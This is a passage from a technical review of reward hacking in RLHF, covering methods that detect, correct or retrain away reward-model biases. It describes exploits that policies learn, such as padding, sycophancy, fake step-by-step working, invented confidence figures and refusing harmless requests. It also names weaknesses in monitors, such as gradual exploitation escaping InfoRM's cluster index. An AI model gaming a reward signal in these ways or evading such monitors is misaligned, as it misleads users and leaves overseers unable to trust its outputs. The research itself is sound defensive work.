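where h is the original vector. Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, the first represents padding, and the score is half the first coordinate plus the second. A padded wrong answer at (4, 1) scores 3 and a concise correct one at (1, 2) scores 2.5. Without the first coordinate the scores are 1 and 2, so the correct answer wins.

The correction for length raised the newer models' accuracy on padded answers by 2 to 19 points and changed their accuracy on concise ones by less than 1 point. After the correction, DeBERTa was at roughly chance on both, because it had been using only length. The corresponding correction for hedging cut the average accuracy loss from 22.6 points to almost zero.

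The hedging correction also made the reward model's preference for direct answers over hedged ones depend more on whether it ranked the question's answers correctly. Before the correction, Skywork's Llama-based model scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked wrongly. After the correction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%.

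Corrections for answer order worked less consistently. On the maths problems, DeBERTa's variation across positions fell from 28 points to 4, but the smallest Skywork model's fell only from 17 to 16. The best strength for the correction can also differ between models. When responses carried a label of low, medium or high confidence, removing the full component from Skywork's larger Qwen-based model raised the correlation between the label it preferred and whether its answer was right from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing half the component did no harm.

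Applying the corrections for length, answer order, hedging and stated confidence together lowered the average RewardBench 2 score only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The corrections' benefits in use were also modest. When each reward model chose the best of 64 maths solutions, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

The correction did not fix sycophancy. On BigBench, a varied collection of tasks, the larger Qwen-based model accepted wrong suggestions less often (16.0%, down from 36.5%), but correct suggestions also helped it less often on questions it had got wrong (16.8%, down from 57.0%). On maths, the Allen Institute model accepted wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%), and the benefit from correct ones fell sharply.

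Removing one direction from the activations lowers the reward for agreement equally whether the user is right or wrong, but agreement is good only when the user is right. Fein and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could tell these two kinds of agreement apart from the activations. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. For telling padded answers from concise ones, the range was 0.84 to 1.00. They expect a simple linear correction to fail for model style as well, because style is mixed up with content.

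### When a correction moves the problem

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still change the policy in other ways. Suppose a developer subtracts 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 15-token hedge then lowers the reward by 1.2 points, so the penalty encourages the policy to sound more certain, even though it is based only on length. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which suppressing one spurious feature shifts optimisation towards another that is correlated with it.

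They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork's Llama-based reward model, with penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs for each. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Runs without the penalty stayed at the starting model's level on these measures, so the penalty caused these changes.

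It is less certain that the damage came through confidence, because the rise in confidence was small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy. A policy penalised for length may also have had less space to work towards an answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Sycophancy showed no statistically reliable change, although it has also been linked to length. Among 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, those that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalising length could therefore favour endorsement in some settings.

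An audit on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably detect substitution, because training changes which responses the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that have the same reward model, correction and audit data but different starting policies. After training, the first policy improves without acquiring another bias, the second improves but acquires one, the third acquires one without improving, and the fourth gets worse without acquiring one. The audit scores are identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward of each response in the audit.

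Evaluating the policies trained with and without the correction distinguishes the cases. The researchers recommend doing this with at least two starting policies, through either best-of-n sampling or policy training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This can rule out substitution only among the measured features. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show a clean improvement. Twelve reported better policies but did not report what happened to other features.

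A retest of an earlier length correction by Huang and colleagues (2025) shows how an audit can mislead. Across all prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, and there the average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, with the sign reversed for several models. The two measures differ because some prompts call for longer answers, and answers to those prompts also tend to score higher. Removing that pattern is weak evidence of how length affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt. With the Allen Institute model, the correction lowered best-of-64 accuracy on maths by 3.6 points.

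### Finding biases that nobody listed

Each test so far starts with a suspected feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The language model is given the prompt, both responses and which one scored higher.

A second language model tests each suggestion by editing both responses. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The editor changes as little else as possible, so that these counterfactual tests show how the same response would have scored with one thing changed. He and colleagues then train the explainer with direct preference optimisation, using the suggestions that pass both tests as preferred examples and an equal number of those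 that don't as rejected ones.

In one pair of responses to "Solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0", where the correct solution is v = −1, the first response reaches v = 24 through faulty algebra and the second gives v = 4 with no working. The reward model scored them 4.8 and 2.4. Adding step-by-step working to the second response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the working from the first lowered its score by 3.6. Neither answer was right, so the reward model was rewarding the appearance of working.

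Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter would pass, so many of the successes could be luck. The edits can also change an answer's substance. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. The suggested behaviour was answering directly, but the edit also supplied a clear correct answer.

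From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspected exploits: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, sounding decisive and adding precise statements of uncertainty. The last is consistent with the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues found, because an invented "80–90% confidence" can make an answer look more expert, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" admits doubt. An audit that tested only vague hedges would miss the effect of precise ones.

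To reduce the biases, the researchers added the suspect behaviours to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring those responses below the preferred ones. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such exploits, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the biases. This was also true of the other two reward models they tested.

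Passing both tests shows that a behaviour affects the score, but not that people would object to it. A language model separated suspected exploits from legitimate preferences. Repeating the user's context, for example, might reassure someone that the answer took their situation into account. Only the people who use the answers can decide whether such a behaviour is an exploit or a legitimate preference.

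### Sparse autoencoders and formatting

The activations inside a reward model mix many properties of the text, so no single number in them represents, say, bold type. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector h into a list f with one number per dictionary entry, called a feature, and its decoder uses f to build an approximation ĥ of the original. A common training loss is

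loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ |fⱼ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. Because only a few features are active at once, people can often work out what each one responds to. For example, one feature in a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use such dictionaries to make reward models less sensitive to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain text. They selected ten of the features that were consistently more active for the Markdown version and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response, without changing the model's weights. Most of the formatting features were in the network's first few layers.

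In RM-Bench's Hard setting, the wrong answer has the better formatting, and in its Easy setting the correct answer does. Across six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1. Accuracy fell by 1 point when both answers had the same formatting. The drop on Easy is partly a good sign, because formatting had been helping the reward models pick the right answer.

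But much of the bias remained. The average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy fell from 42 points to about 30, and the best model reached only 61% on Hard. The features also transferred poorly between some reward models. Suppressing features chosen for a Skywork model raised a Tulu model's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its overall average fell by 6.5 points.

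Fein and colleagues' results on length and hedging suggest that an autoencoder isn't always necessary. Sun and colleagues argue that it is essential, because subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But their comparison subtracts the same vector from every response, whether or not it contains formatting, while Fein and colleagues remove only as much of a direction as each response contains, just before the model computes the score.

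### Reconstructing a reward from the policy

An audit of a reward model can't show which of its biases a policy has exploited. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses samples from the language model before and after RLHF. The formula for the optimal policy implies that if a response has become much more probable, its reward was high relative to the alternatives. IR³ trains a new reward network to pick out one response by the trained policy from a set that includes four by the starting model. In tests with known reward models, the new network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original scores.

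A sparse autoencoder then splits each reconstructed score into contributions from individual features. IR³ also requires examples already labelled as reward hacking. It compares each feature's average contribution on these examples with its usual contribution, and flags the feature if its average on the hacked examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above usual. For example, IR³ would flag a feature that usually adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but adds an average of 0.9 on hacked examples, which is 2.3 standard deviations higher.

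Beigi and colleagues then used the size of the flagged features' total contribution to detect hacking in other responses. They compared this detector with the proxy score and with simple rules, such as using response length to detect the length exploit. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling hacked responses from others.

| Kind of exploitation | Proxy score | Simple rule | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
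| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Longer answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The paper's introduction summarises this as 0.86–0.91 for IR³ against 0.58–0.79 for proxy thresholds, but the second range covers both the proxy score and the simple rules. The proxy score alone reached 0.68–0.72. For long answers, the simple rule came fairly close to IR³ with far fewer resources.

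The flagged features can also guide repairs. When the researchers trained the policy further with a penalty on these features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

IR³ needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of exploitation, so someone must already know what the exploit looks like. It also runs only after training has finished. The labels have the same problem as the length tests. If annotators mark long answers as hacked without checking whether they contain more information, IR³ may flag features that people value.

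## Adversarial search: generating comparisons the reward model gets wrong

Most bias audits need someone to suspect a feature in advance or supply examples of an exploit. Adversarial search instead generates new responses and keeps those that the reward model seems to misjudge, whatever the cause. A developer can then add corrected comparisons to the training data. Because nobody has judged the new responses, each method needs another way to identify the reward model's mistakes.

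### REFORM: steering the search with the reward model

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which looks for two kinds of error. A false negative is a good response that scores below the known bad response to the same prompt. A false positive is a bad response that scores above the known good one.

To find false negatives, REFORM starts with a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, the search considers the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. Suppose an answer to the carpet question begins "Blot the stain with", and the candidates include "cold" and "cool". If "cold" gives a score of 1.2 and "cool" gives 0.4, the search continues with "cool". Many such choices can lower the score greatly while each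 word remains plausible.

For false positives, REFORM trains another policy on the same comparisons with winners and losers swapped, so it learns to write bad responses. The search then picks the tokens that raise the score most. It did not always find a false positive. It found more when it could choose from ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

REFORM searches only around the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these have the most influence on a reward model. They are also the pairs in which the good response outscores the bad one by the most. A loss of 0.02 means a gap of 3.9 points, so a false negative there must score at least 3.9 points below the original good response. The method keeps the variants that reverse the order, pairs each variant of a good response with the original bad one and vice versa, and trains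 a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

### Is a generated response still good or bad?

REFORM treats a response as good if the policy trained on ordinary labels wrote it, and as bad if the policy trained on swapped labels did. No person or separate model checks the response before it enters the training data.

This is risky because the search selects for low scores, and a low score is often correct. Suppose 90 of 100 responses from the first policy are good and 10 are bad, and the reward model gives low scores to 10% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. The filter keeps 9 good responses and 8 bad ones, so almost half of the supposed corrections would teach the reward model something false.

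Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to rate the generated responses, and by these ratings most kept the intended quality. But the models rated only harmfulness, and the evaluation measured how close each variant's rating was to the original response's. In one published example, a user asks how to attack a financial institution. The preferred and rejected responses both explain how, and the reward model scores them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM's variant of the preferred response is a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which scores −1.21. The refusal is clearly safer than either original, so the reward model ranked the responses wrongly on safety. Yet the variant would do poorly in this evaluation because it is less harmful than the response it replaced.

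Training on new pairs like this one teaches the reward model to rank a garbled refusal above fluent harmful advice, which also makes it more tolerant of garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that this does little harm in training, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that writes readable text. They also suggest asking people to label the generated responses, which would settle most doubts about quality.

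### What retraining with REFORM achieved

The experiments used HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, another dataset of safety preferences. To test robustness, the researchers had a Llama model alter the preferred test responses by padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. They then measured how much each alteration reduced the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher.

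REFORM made the reward models more robust on average, although they became slightly worse at handling capital letters. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement of 35% to 45% across models based on Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. With about a seventh as many training pairs, REFORM also beat RRM, a method that adds comparisons with responses to other prompts.

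Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops are 3 and 9 pairs and could be due to chance. Policies trained with the new reward models were slightly less harmful, according to Gemini, and about as readable as before.

The new pairs worked only when mixed with the original data. Fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, close to chance. Penalising changes to its internal activations raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

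### Why reward models disagree on unfamiliar responses

Another way to find errors is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and look for responses on which they disagree. Suppose careful answers in the training data are always longer than careless ones. One reward model may learn to reward care and another to reward length. They agree on every training pair but disagree about a long, careless answer. The data do not determine which rule is right, so what each model learns depends on chance differences in training.

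Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured these differences in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to share a mistake. The gap remained in larger models, and disagreement between reward models grew as a policy trained against one of them.

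An ensemble can use this disagreement by combining its members' scores cautiously. Suppose four of five reward models like the neatly formatted bleach answer and one does not:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Detergent | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean and median rank bleach above detergent, while the minimum and the variance penalty rank detergent higher because they give more weight to a single low score. The drawback is that one faulty reward model can cause a good answer to be rejected. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the minimum generally did worse than the other three rules.

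These calculations also require the models' scores to share a zero point, which comparisons don't determine. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

The ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. But they did not eliminate it. All the members had learned from the same comparisons, including any spurious features in them, and no way of combining scores helps when every member makes the same mistake. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, those trained for factual consistency wrote ones that were too short, and chatbots trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats.

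Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several approaches, including attaching many output layers to one shared network, training small add-on modules called LoRA adapters, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. It reports that ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. This fits the 2023 results, since models that share less of their training can differ more in their mistakes.

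### Adv-RM: a response one model likes and another does not

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, turn disagreement into a target for reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second one scores very low. The policy's reward is

R₁ − λ · R₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and a much lower value otherwise,

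where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and the threshold is the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. Suppose λ is 10. A response with scores of 1 and −2 earns 21, while one with scores of 3 and 1 earns −7, although the target likes the second response more. The large λ steers the search towards responses that the second model considers terrible. Without it, the policy could succeed with good responses that one model merely likes more than the other does.

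In a test with a gold reward model, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. A response counted as a success if the target rated it above average but the gold model put it in roughly the bottom 2.5% of ordinary responses. The success rate fell to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models and to zero without the threshold.

The researchers then attacked three reward models near the top of RewardBench, including the 70-billion-parameter model from the HelpSteer2 work. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses for each attack without knowing which method had produced the responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge disagreed with the reward model.

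| Reward model | Text it overrated | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | Repetition of the prompt | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| NVIDIA, Llama 70B | Gibberish inside long answers | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The human judgments show that the second reward model was usually correct when it disagreed with the first. They also show the limits of AI judges, since Llama 405B missed most of the failures that people found in the 70-billion-parameter model. The attacks transferred poorly between reward models, so a developer would need to repeat the search for each new one.

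Ordinary over-optimisation found far fewer errors than Adv-RM. Even after three times the optimal amount of training, the policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds some failures that a normal policy might take a long time to reach, or never reach.

To repair the target, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response that the target scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model, and repeated the attack. Policies then improved for two to three times as many steps before quality fell, but their best performance rose only slightly. Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

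The experiments also raise doubts about penalising disagreement during policy training. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for Adv-RM's responses, where disagreement was much larger. A variance penalty would therefore add noise to many harmless choices, but it could still help when a policy produces very unfamiliar text.

### The Leader–Follower game

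Adv-RM attacks with one policy. In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues proposed a search with two. A policy called the Leader answers a prompt, and another called the Follower reads the prompt and the answer, then writes an alternative. Five preference models each predict the probability that the Leader's answer is better. The players optimise

min over Leaders of max over Followers of the average Var(x, y, y′),

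where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and Var is the variance of the five predictions. The Follower tries to create disagreement and the Leader tries to prevent it.

The Leader adapts so that the Follower cannot simply exploit quirks in one fixed set of answers. In a test of instruction following, a Follower trained against an adapting Leader did better on all four measures than one trained against a fixed Leader. KL penalties keep both players close to their starting models and give the game a unique solution when the sets of prompts and answers are finite. The algorithm provably converges to that solution, but the proof does not cover the neural-network version used in the experiments.

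Disagreement only suggests an error, so the paper separately defines what the search should find. A prompt and two answers form an adversarial triplet if the average of the five predictions picks the wrong winner and the true preference is more than ε away from 50%. With ε = 0.3, a triplet counts if 85% of people prefer the first answer and the ensemble's average prediction is 40%. It does not count if only 55% do, because that is nearly a tie.

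The experiments used a language model instead of people as the oracle, the source of the preferences treated as true. On held-out pairs, the ensemble matched the oracle 92.0% of the time in the tenth of pairs where its members disagreed least and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most.

The researchers flagged a triplet if its disagreement was high enough to fall in the top 10% for the untrained policies. They queried the oracle on 1,600 triplets from each pair of policies. The share of triplets that were flagged and that the reward model got wrong rose from 4.4% before training to 9.6% after. Counting only clear preferences (ε = 0.3), it rose from 2.6% to 7.0%.

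However, an annotator would have found slightly more errors per label by labelling the untrained policies' triplets at random, although more of these errors might be near-ties. The ensemble was wrong on 34.3% of all the untrained policies' triplets, compared with 29.7% of the trained policies' flagged triplets. The trained policies did produce more flagged errors per generated triplet, but this is useful only if generating text costs more than labelling it. The experiments were small and did not test whether retraining on the errors improves the ensemble. They also used preference models, which may have more errors to find than scalar reward models if the √K argument described earlier applies to them.

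### Conflict-aware sampling: asking people about disputed answers

A developer with only one reward model can compare it with the policy. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for prompts where the reward model gives a high score to a response the policy is unlikely to write, or a low score to one it is likely to write. They then ask people for feedback on these cases.

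For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and two measures compare its probabilities with the reward model's scores. The proxy-policy alignment conflict score (PACS) applies to a single response:

PACS = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|.

As in GRPO, the reward and log-probability are standardised against those of the other responses to the same prompt. A response whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1 standard deviation below average has a PACS of 2.5.

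The other measure compares the two rankings of all N responses:

K = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs that the policy and the reward model put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Eight responses form 28 pairs. If the rankings agree on 8 and disagree on 20, K is −0.43. Liu and colleagues call this the Kendall–Tau distance, although a higher value means more agreement. The method selects prompts with a low K and a high average PACS, up to whatever number of labels the developer can afford.

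Either the reward model or the policy may be wrong when they conflict. The reward model may be correcting a flaw in the policy, or it may be rewarding something harmful that the policy rarely writes, so the method collects labels in both cases. Length may also create conflicts. The log-probabilities in the published examples, which range from −462 to −262, appear to be totals over whole responses, and such totals fall as a response gets longer. PACS could therefore flag a good answer just because it is long.

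To test the method on safety, Liu and colleagues trained a policy and a smaller reward model on mostly different categories of harm. For helpfulness, they trained the two on largely separate parts of HH-RLHF. Stronger reward models or GPT-4o provided the labels in place of humans. The table shows average gold scores after retraining the reward model and then the policy, using labels from the stronger reward models. A higher threshold selects fewer responses, and the random samples were the same size as the conflict-aware ones.

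| Responses labelled | Safety, threshold 1.4 (lower is better) | Safety, threshold 1.6 (lower is better) | Helpfulness, threshold 1.0 (higher is better) | Helpfulness, threshold 1.5 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 3.92 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| Random | 2.27 | −0.64 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| High conflict | 1.59 | −2.90 | 2.33 | 3.36 |

Conflict-aware sampling beat random sampling at every threshold in the main results, and it also did so with GPT-4o's labels. But random sampling improved as the threshold rose too, even though a higher threshold only makes a random sample smaller. Better targeting therefore can't explain all of the improvement at higher thresholds. Using fewer labels also helped, perhaps because the small reward model overfitted to the larger sets.

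The method is likely to miss errors that the policy and the reward model share. Liu and colleagues assume that agreement between the two carries little risk when the starting policy is strong. Sycophancy is a counterexample, because a policy that already flatters users will agree with a reward model that favours flattery. Training can then make the flattery much more common.

### What each method needs

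| Method | Models used to find errors | New human labels | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORM | One reward model and two policies | None, though people could check the responses | More robust to most alterations tested |
| Adv-RM | Two reward models and an attacking policy | None for training | Policy quality declines later |
| Leader–Follower game | Five preference models and two policies | Intended, but simulated in the experiments | Untested |
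| Conflict-aware sampling | One reward model and one policy | Intended, but simulated in the experiments | Better gold scores than random sampling |

Without new labels, REFORM relies on the policies that write the responses, and Adv-RM relies on the second reward model. Adv-RM has better evidence for this reliance, because people confirmed most of its attacks. However, every adversarial response it adds is a losing one, so a reward model could learn that unusual text is always bad. REFORM adds unusual responses as both winners and losers, which makes that shortcut less useful.

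### Does retraining remove a weakness or move it?

Adv-RM provides the best evidence that retraining can remove a weakness. Its attacks succeeded less often after each round of retraining and stopped working after two. But the search relies on disagreement between two reward models. If both share an error, the attack fails even though the target is still wrong, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

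Other results suggest that retraining can create new problems. REFORM's models became slightly more sensitive to changes in capitalization, though they improved on the other alterations. Policies did worse when Adv-RM added many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs, probably because the pairs were too similar. Retraining also failed in a test of Dynalize, a method covered below that adds penalties during policy training.

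Even when retraining improves a reward model, the adversarial search may have contributed little. In the RewardExplainer experiments, ordinary preference data produced most of the gain in resistance to exploits. Adv-RM provides stronger evidence that the search helps, because its reward models allowed more stable policy training than those from RRM, which adds randomly chosen responses instead of adversarial ones. A stricter test would be to attack a retrained reward model with a different search from the one that supplied its new training pairs, for example by running Adv-RM against a model trained with REFORM, and have people judge the results.

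## InfoRM and Adversarial Reward Auditing: detecting exploitation from internal activations

The searches in the previous section look for a reward model's weaknesses before a policy exploits them. InfoRM and Adversarial Reward Auditing instead examine the responses that a policy writes during training, using the vectors that a reward model computes before it outputs a score. These vectors may differ even when the scores match, for example when one response scores 3 because it is accurate and another scores 3 because it is long. Sparse autoencoders split such a vector into features that people can label, whereas these detectors use the whole vector.

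### Keeping only what predicts the preference

In *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), everything that affects the score has to pass through a short vector S, called an information bottleneck. A language model with an extra layer turns the prompt and response into a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of S. The reward model draws S at random from these distributions, and a small network turns it into a score. Training aims to maximise

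I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text, Y is the annotator's choice and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards S for predicting the choice. The second charges for anything else that S reveals about the text.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real text, so the researchers minimise an approximation:

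loss = −log σ(winner's score − loser's score) + λ · (KL for the winner + KL for the loser).

Each KL term compares the distribution of S for that response with a standard normal distribution. A coordinate that always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information. Suppose a coordinate has mean 1 for winners and −1 for losers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It adds 0.82 to the KL term for each response, which raises the training loss by 0.16 per pair if λ is 0.1. Keeping the coordinate reduces the total loss if it lowers the Bradley–Terry loss from 0.69 to 0.31, but not if it lowers the Bradley–Terry loss only to 0.60.

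The labels alone determine what counts as irrelevant. If length helps predict the winner, the bottleneck will keep it unless other information in S already explains the choices. The bottleneck still reduced the problem in practice, since policies trained against InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained against an ordinary reward model.

Miao and colleagues also repeated the gold reward experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold score kept rising with InfoRM, but with the ordinary proxy it rose and then fell, most clearly when the researchers had flipped 25% of the labels. On held-out helpfulness comparisons from the same source as the training data, the ordinary reward model was 73.6% accurate and InfoRM 73.7%, so this accuracy would not have predicted the difference in gold scores. InfoRM did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common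 misconceptions, scoring 46.9% against the ordinary model's 40.6%.

### The cluster separation index

When the researchers plotted the bottleneck vectors, most exploitative responses lay far from the responses that the starting model had written. GPT-4 had identified these exploitative responses by looking for excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. The cluster separation index turns this pattern into a number:

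1. InfoRM computes a vector for each response from the starting model and each response from the trained policy.
2. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups the trained policy's vectors, and the average of each group gives its centre.
3. For each centre, the method finds the distance to the nearest vector from the starting model.
4. It multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the group and adds up the results.

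Suppose the starting model's vectors include (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the trained policy writes 100 responses. If all of them form one group centred on (0.1, 0), which is 0.1 from the nearest starting vector, (0, 0), the index is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If 10 of them move to a group centred on (4, 4), which is 5 from the nearest starting vector, (1, 0), the index rises to 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 5 = 59.

During training against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared in the plots, and then stayed high. The same pattern appeared on 16 datasets. When the policy trained against InfoRM, the index stayed much lower. Because the index measures outliers, it was bound to rise when they appeared, so the evidence that it tracks exploitation comes from GPT-4's labels.

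The researchers propose stopping training when the change in the index since the last check is more than ten times the average of earlier changes. If earlier changes averaged 2, a change of 25 would stop the run. Gradual exploitation could go undetected, because if the index rises by 5 at every check, each change only equals the earlier average.

The index can also miss scattered outliers. DBSCAN assigns isolated points to no group, but the published pseudocode treats them together as one more group. Two outliers on opposite sides of the main group could therefore have a centre near its middle and add almost nothing to the index.

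Miao and colleagues report that the index does not work with the internal vectors of ordinary reward models, which are more spread out and whose outlying responses are not reliably exploitative. A developer can still train a policy against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, as the researchers did when they observed the jump at step 600. But this requires training a second reward model and running it on test responses throughout policy training, and the index changes only after some delay.

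### Measuring distance relative to the usual spread

A longer version of the work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), replaces the cluster index with Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ is the average of the starting model's vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together.

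Suppose the starting model's responses have two uncorrelated coordinates, both with mean 0, and standard deviations of 3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Response A is at (3, 0) and response B is at (0, 2). A is farther from the centre in ordinary distance, 3 against 2. But A's Mahalanobis distance is only 1, because 3 is one standard deviation in the first coordinate, and the starting model's responses often vary that much. B's is 4, because 2 is four standard deviations from the mean in the second coordinate.

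If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. In two dimensions, the probability of a distance of at least 1 is 61%, and of at least 4 is 0.03%. The method flags a response if this probability is below a threshold such as 1%, so it would flag B but not A. The share of flagged responses measures how severe the exploitation is.

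The actual false-alarm rate may not be exactly 1%. The researchers keep only the vectors within a high-probability region to bring them closer to a normal distribution. Removing the tails shrinks the estimated spread, which makes moderately unusual responses easier to flag.

They tested the distance on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. When policies were trained against ordinary reward models, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Late in training, GPT-4 also preferred these policies' answers to the starting model's less often, which is better evidence of falling quality than the rise in flagged responses. Mahalanobis distance separated the responses that GPT-4 had labelled exploitative from the others, whereas the two groups overlapped heavily when measured by ordinary distance from the centre.

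### Using the distance as a penalty

The same distance can enter the reward during policy training:

reward = score − c · D(s).

If A scores 2, B scores 3 and c is 0.5, their rewards are 1.5 and 1, so training favours A. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the bottleneck vector stays near the usual ones.

The table compares policies trained against InfoRM with this penalty to policies trained against InfoRM in two other ways. It gives the percentages of wins and losses, as judged by GPT-4, on test prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. The remaining comparisons were ties.

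| Starting model | Against no penalty, helpful | Against no penalty, harmless | Against KL penalty, helpful | Against KL penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
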